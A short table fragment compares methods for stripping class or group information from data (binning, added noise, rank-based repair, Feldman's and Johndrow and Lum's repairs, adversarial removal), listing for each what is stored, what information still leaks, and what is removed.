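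| Each sample's own values | None | Whatever the row already revealed | The sample's overall level |
| Binning | Class and saved bin edges | Values split by an edge, and differences in shape | Class averages and detail within bins |
| Added noise | Class | Small differences that add up over many columns | Class averages and fine detail |
| Ranks with random tie-breaking | Class and saved class distributions | Correlations between features | Class differences and some detail in tied values |
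| Feldman and colleagues' repair | Group and saved group distributions | Correlations, and yes-or-no features | Group differences |
| Johndrow and Lum's chained repair | Group and a fitted model for each feature | Whatever the fitted models miss | Group differences, including in correlations |
| Adversarial removal | None, once training is over | Whatever the adversary missed | Anything the encoder can't separate from the class |
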